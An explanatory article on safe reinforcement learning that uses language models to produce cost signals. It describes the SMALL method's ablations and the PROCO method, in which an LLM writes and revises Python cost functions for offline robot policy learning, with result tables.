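| HAPPO without costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers for the rule's vector | 13.9 | 34.5 |
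| SMALL without the yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL without the second language model | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| SMALL without the descriptor | 7.9 | 9.6 |

The random vector led to more violations than having no cost at all, which is good evidence that the rule's meaning matters. Without the yes-or-no answer, the robots became so cautious that they lost more than half their reward, as one would expect if similarity alone penalizes agents for being near a hazard. The fifth row is hard to reconcile with the fourth, because removing the second language model should also remove its answer, yet reward rose and violations nearly doubled. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

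Multiplying by a similarity score also changes the units of the cost. Suppose the score is 0.6 for each step the delivery robot spends in the corridor. The fast route's 40 steps then have a measured cost of 24, which is below the budget of 25, so the robot takes the fast route every time. Similarity depends partly on wording, so rephrasing a rule could change how many violations a budget allows. If the second language model misses a violation, the cost is zero whatever the similarity score.

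Wang and colleagues' benchmark also includes a motorway, where five learning cars drive among five others under one of four rules from the UK Highway Code. SMALL reduced violations of all four rules, but in some cases it also reduced the reward by 10% to 15%. Since none of the baselines used a cost, these results show that using the predicted cost is better than using none, but not how close it comes to the true cost. Wang and colleagues also give no error rate for the second model's answers.

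SMALL's descriptor, another hand-written program, picks out the important details from the text observation. Wang and colleagues call it brittle because a new sensor or data format could break it. Most rules in their benchmark concern one agent or a pair of agents. A rule about the whole group, such as keeping traffic flowing, would need a description of all the cars together.

### Letting a language model write the cost function

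A language model can also write the cost function as a program, so the model doesn't have to be consulted at every step. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called PROCO, which learns from recorded data that contains few or no violations.

A policy can learn unsafe behavior from recordings that contain no unsafe steps. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the recording ends in a safe state, but the robot could not have avoided the collision without the operator. A policy trained on the recording may copy the approach to the obstacle, with no operator to stop it. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, plain imitation of recordings without unsafe steps met the safety limit on none of 17 tasks.

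PROCO gives a language model the safety rule, an explanation of each number in the robot's observation, and an instruction to write a Python function slightly stricter than the rule. A program then tests the function on recorded data. The function must flag all of up to 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, the language model gets the test result and revises the function, up to ten times.

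In one box-pushing task, the rule was to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not to touch pillars. GPT o4-mini wrote three versions, each with a distance below which the state counted as unsafe:

| Version | Distance to hazard | Distance to pillar | Safe samples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | within the target of 10% to 30% |

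Testing matters even when the rule is a single number, such as a walking robot's speed limit of 2.3415. The robot's observation contains its speed only at the end of each step, and it may have moved faster during the step. A function with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15%. A human programmer who had only the written rule could easily also have set the margin too low.

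### Why PROCO wants false alarms

The strictness helps PROCO find states from which a violation is unavoidable. PROCO trains neural networks on the recordings to predict the robot's next state, then uses them to simulate what could follow each recorded state. The predictions get worse with every step, so by default PROCO looks only one step ahead. With a wider unsafe zone, a robot heading for an obstacle is more likely to enter the zone within that step. As a precaution, PROCO counts a simulated step as unsafe if any of its five best networks predicts a state that the cost function flags.

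It then learns a value for each state:

V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t)

Here h is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. V is the highest value h will reach in the future under the best possible policy, whereas an ordinary cost critic adds up future costs. When a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, h isn't positive because the car hasn't crashed yet, but V is positive because no action can prevent the crash.

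These deliberate false alarms make sense only for a hard constraint. If a function flags 10% of safe steps, a run of 1,000 safe steps has a cost of 100, four times a budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian with that budget would keep raising its multiplier until the robot avoided the flagged states and lost a lot of reward. A developer who wants to use a language model's code with a budget should ask for an accurate function instead of a strict one.

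Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning from recorded data. They removed all unsafe steps from the training data and kept 100 of them to test the cost functions. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks. A scaled cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

| Method | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Cost, alone | Cost, with PROCO | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO |
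| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gain in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the original policies earned some of their reward by breaking the rules. The strict cost function probably accounts for some of the rest. With FISOR, leaving out the instruction to be stricter raised average reward from 0.14 to 0.17 and average cost from 0.60 to 1.51.

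Revising the functions also reduced the average cost, from 1.45 with the first versions to 0.90 after up to five revisions and 0.60 after up to ten. Even the first versions gave a much lower cost than the 10.70 of FISOR alone, without any known unsafe samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results comparable to GPT o4-mini's, while policies based on DeepSeek R1's functions were less safe.

### Checking a function that a model wrote

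A person still has to explain the observation to the language model. For the box-pushing task, the explanation covered the order of the radar readings and the formula that converts them into distances. It also covered why a reading never reaches zero distance on contact, which is that the objects have width. Someone who knows all this could write the cost function with little more effort. The language model mainly saves time on revisions. Ten rounds took 12 minutes in one environment, while training the policy took almost two hours.

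The result is a short program with named thresholds, which is much easier to inspect and correct than a similarity between two vectors. An engineer can see that the program treats 0.45 metres from a hazard as unsafe, and change the number if it is wrong. The program also always gives the same output for the same input, and takes very little compute to run.

PROCO revises the cost function on the same 100 unsafe samples until it passes, so a pass is weaker evidence of accuracy than a pass on fresh samples would be. A function that misses 3% of unsafe states would pass a test on 100 fresh, randomly chosen unsafe samples only about 5% of the time, so passing that test would be good evidence of a lower miss rate. PROCO's test is still useful, but it can't detect errors about hazards that none of the samples contains.

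PROCO depends on observations whose numbers have a known meaning, such as a speed or a distance, whereas a robot with a camera receives only pixels. Xue and colleagues suggest using vision-language models for such tasks. ShieldVLA scores safety this way and doesn't need a hand-written descriptor, but it lacks the readable program. A developer would have to compare its scores with human judgements of images from the robot's own work, and repeat the comparison as the policy changes.
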